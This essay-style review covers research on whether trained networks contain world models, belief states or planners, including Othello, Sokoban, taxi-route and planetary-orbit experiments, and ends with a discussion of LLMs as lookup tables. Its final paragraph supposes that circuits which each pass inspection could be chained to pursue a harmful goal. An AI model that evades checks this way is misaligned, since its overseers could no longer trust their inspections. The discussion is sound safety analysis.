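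Provers could help researchers improve their definitions. Someone could propose a definition of a planner, then ask one AI system to prove that every sufficiently good policy contains a planner and another to construct a good policy without one. A counterexample might be a simple rule like the one for the lift, which would show that the environment class is too easy, or it might be an ordinary planner that the definition wrongly excludes. Researchers would still have to decide which it was. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians develop good conjectures by struggling with open problems, so handing the whole process to AI might make good definitions harder to find.

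The resulting proof may also be hard to understand. Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the AI's proof before explaining it to other researchers. An engineer could use a structure theorem before anyone fully understood its proof, if the proof gave a practical procedure for extracting the structure. A proof showing only that a planner exists somewhere in the network would be much less useful.

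## Checking the theorems against trained networks

A necessity theorem covers every system that reaches a given level of capability within a given budget, so one network that does this without the required structure would refute it. Experiments can't prove such a theorem, because however many capable networks have the structure, an untried design may not need it. But experiments can suggest which structures are worth trying to prove necessary, and in what kinds of environment.

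Refuting a theorem is also hard, because researchers may fail to find a structure that is there. This happened in one of the best-known experiments of this kind, which used the board game Othello.

### Belief states in networks that predict

Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. This is a hidden Markov model, a source whose output depends on a state that the observer can't see. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to infer the state from the bits. After 01, the next bit must be the random one. After 10, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the observer can't tell which of the two bits was random. But the odds for the bit after that differ. It is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01, and has a 75% chance of being 1 if the observer saw 10.

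The observer's probabilities for the hidden states form a belief state. A predictor can treat two histories alike without losing accuracy only if they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Grouping histories by this rule gives the minimal predictive states, a version of Myhill–Nerode with probabilities in place of required outputs. A recurrent network receives the past only through its internal state, so if it predicts as well as possible, that state must differ between histories in different groups. This is a necessity theorem, but it is only a mapping claim and assumes optimal prediction.

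A transformer can look back at its activations for every earlier token, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers have belief states anyway. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this source the possible beliefs form a fractal. The residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to, had 64 numbers per token. The researchers used linear regression to find a plane in this 64-dimensional space on which the activations reproduced the fractal.

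The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the regression was fitted to 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the points collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't simply an artefact of the regression. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces such shapes to a restricted form of belief updating that attention can carry out.

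Another source emitted two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). But regression recovered these beliefs only from all the layers together. A transformer built by hand also solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so no theorem can guarantee that a linear decoder will always find a perfect predictor's beliefs.

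Later experiments bear on whether a limited budget forces structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent sources side by side and gave the network a single symbol for each combination of outputs. Tracking the sources jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The network's activations settled into about 11 dimensions. A larger network, with 480 dimensions, had ample room for joint tracking but also tended to track the sources separately. When noise made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still started with about 10 dimensions and expanded only later. The compact structure therefore came from a bias in training rather than a lack of space, so a theorem about budgets alone wouldn't predict it.

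A network's architecture also affects which internal structures it forms. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares networks that predict random walks on a grid, where each walk must end at a fixed point after a set number of steps. In the transformers, the first attention block extracted a description of the walker's situation, and later layers turned it into predictions. Recurrent networks predicted just as well without a separate stage for that description. This is a counterexample to the claim that optimal prediction requires a separate stage for the world's state. It doesn't contradict the information claim, since the recurrent networks must still have stored whatever their predictions depended on.

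### The board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of squares, never a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation of games, they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from another network's training games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

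Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. Linear probes got the state of a square wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

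That conclusion was wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that linear probes work well if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. The players alternate, so the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers described the structure in the wrong terms. Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

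*MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers who study the insides of networks use "world model" for any representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, while in reinforcement learning the term means a model that predicts what happens next. The Othello probes establish only that the network represents the current state of the board, not that it models what moves do.

The network may also calculate that state using many separate rules, according to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on LessWrong. One commenter thought this might be close to the best the architecture allows, since applying a general rule at every position may take as many resources as storing a separate rule for each. If so, a tight limit on computation would favour the separate rules over the elegant algorithm that a theorist might hope to prove necessary.

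### From decoding to intervention

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Li and colleagues' probes did better than chance even on the untrained network, because its activations contained some information about the moves. To test whether the trained network used the board state that the probes found, they altered its activations to change which disc the probe detected on one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game could reach. They had to edit several consecutive layers, because later layers tended to undo a change made in only one.

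The original belief-state experiments included no such test. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Beliefs in feedback*, using networks trained on data from two agents that react to each other's output. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different history. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief, although the method failed for some other processes. They also proved that any joint sequence can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so finding two separate beliefs in a network doesn't show that two agents produced its data.

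Evidence from more natural text is mixed. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) finds that a model trained on documents containing a hidden variable with eight states tracks a noisier version of an ideal observer's belief about that variable. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests an intervention that changes only the part of a belief that has no effect on the next token. Changes made in the second half of the network mostly persisted, but the network largely reversed those made in earlier layers.

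*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief-like shapes that nobody had deliberately introduced. All eight candidates that qualified for the test responded to interventions, but most scored no better than control clusters. Only one also passed a separate test of prediction. These results show that intervention experiments need controls as much as probing experiments do.

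### A planner that nobody built in

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned to play without an explicit world model or built-in search. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

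For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five moves before acting, its decoded plans became more accurate.

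They also built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent plan the long one. In the last layer, this changed the agent's path in 98.8% of attempts and a box's path in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for vectors from random probes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues likewise found that a chess program's representations of future moves were crucial to its output in some positions (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

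These networks show that training can produce planning, but other good players might not plan. The results suggest looking for a proof in environments where mistakes are irreversible and short rules fail. They don't support Wentworth's stronger claim about a separate search process. The Sokoban agent's plan is spread over the squares of the board and appears in all three layers, and Bush and colleagues' definition of planning allows the agent to predict consequences by any method.

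### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

High accuracy can be easy to reach without a world model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that always allows all seven moves is right in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. One of them, the compression test, checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state.

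"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Some rides followed shortest paths, some followed shortest paths on a map with altered distances, and some were random walks.

| Training rides | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression score (best is 1) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
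| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no network was perfect. The probe could usually read the taxi's location, yet the networks often allowed different turns after two routes that ended at the same place. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained impossible streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so occasional errors don't explain the impossible streets.

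Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it didn't involve distance.

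The test may explain part of this failure. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the orbits may not have contained enough information to work out the force. That wouldn't explain the network's poor predictions for our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces as examples. A simpler explanation is that the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Each planet therefore followed an ellipse, which a network can extend without calculating any force.

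The same paper reports that Othello networks, when trained further to output the board, often produced one with some squares wrong but the correct legal moves. An optimal predictor would have to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves if their legal moves differed later in the game. But the theorem about minimal predictive states doesn't apply to these networks, because they were well short of optimal, with top predictions that were legal only about 90% of the time.

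### Which assumption the failures break

None of these networks refutes Richens and colleagues' theorem, because none meets its conditions. Most clearly, their range of goals is too narrow. The orbit network takes no actions and has one task. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes needed to learn little about streets that such routes avoid. The network trained on random walks did better on every test in the table except legal next turns, where all three scored about 100%.

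*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) isolates the effect of the training task. Transformers trained to predict the next state correctly predicted 100% of the transitions they had seen, but at most 0.4% of the held-out inverse transitions. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. Training the same network on the same paths with a compositional task, which required it to combine steps, raised accuracy on the held-out transitions to 97%.

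The taxi networks also fail the theorem's condition of near-optimal performance, which limits the failure rate for every goal. Nearly all their turns were legal on familiar kinds of rides, but one network completed only 8% of its routes after detours.

The networks also had far more storage than a map of Manhattan needs. Listing the 9,846 streets in Vafa and colleagues' data takes about 36 kilobytes, with 13 bits for each end of a street and 3 for its direction. The smaller network had 89 million parameters, or about 179 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is 5,000 times the space a map needs, so the network had room to store many overlapping rules. A theorem that derives structure from limited resources would therefore not apply to this network, though Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on such limits.

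Direct tests of the recovery theorems are incomplete. Richens and colleagues and Lu and colleagues tested agents that had explicit models, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* relied on Q-values instead of choices alone. A stronger test would train agents without built-in models on the theorem's goals, recover the transition probabilities from their choices, and then alter the corresponding activations to see whether the choices change to match.

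### Are language models lookup tables?

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, posted on LessWrong on 17 March 2026, offers language models as an example of capable behaviour without agent structure. Its author would have expected systems this capable to pursue goals ruthlessly, but thinks current models mostly don't. To explain this, the post proposes that a model stores a huge number of short procedures, overlapping in the same weights, and uses a quick test to choose which to run. It also points out that models often try one strategy after another without learning much from each failure.

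The entries in this kind of table are procedures that work on many inputs, so the argument from size against ordinary lookup tables doesn't rule it out. The Othello network's collection of rules is an example. Simple tables can also sometimes come close to a model's output. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that rules based on short runs of preceding text matched up to 79% of a transformer's top predictions on simple children's stories. But at that rate, if the mismatches were independent, the rules would match 20 predictions in a row less than 1% of the time.

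*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a behavioural claim: a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a task's rarity, compared with its difficulty, matters more for language models than for people. Researchers could test this by altering the rules of a game such as chess. However, the theory is hard to refute without a measure of similarity between tasks.

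Much of the March post concerns a single pass through the network, and its author concedes that long written reasoning complicates the argument. The author worried that each token passes on only about ten bits, but one commenter noted that later passes can also read the activations behind earlier tokens. Another commenter argued that language-model agents do carry out general-purpose search when they reason. On this view, the model and its written notes may together contain a planner, even if no single pass does.

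The most serious objection is that checking each circuit may not make a model safe. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough training could check nearly all of them and remove the bad ones. But as one commenter pointed out, shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, as logic gates can, so every circuit could pass inspection while a long chain of them pursued a harmful goal.
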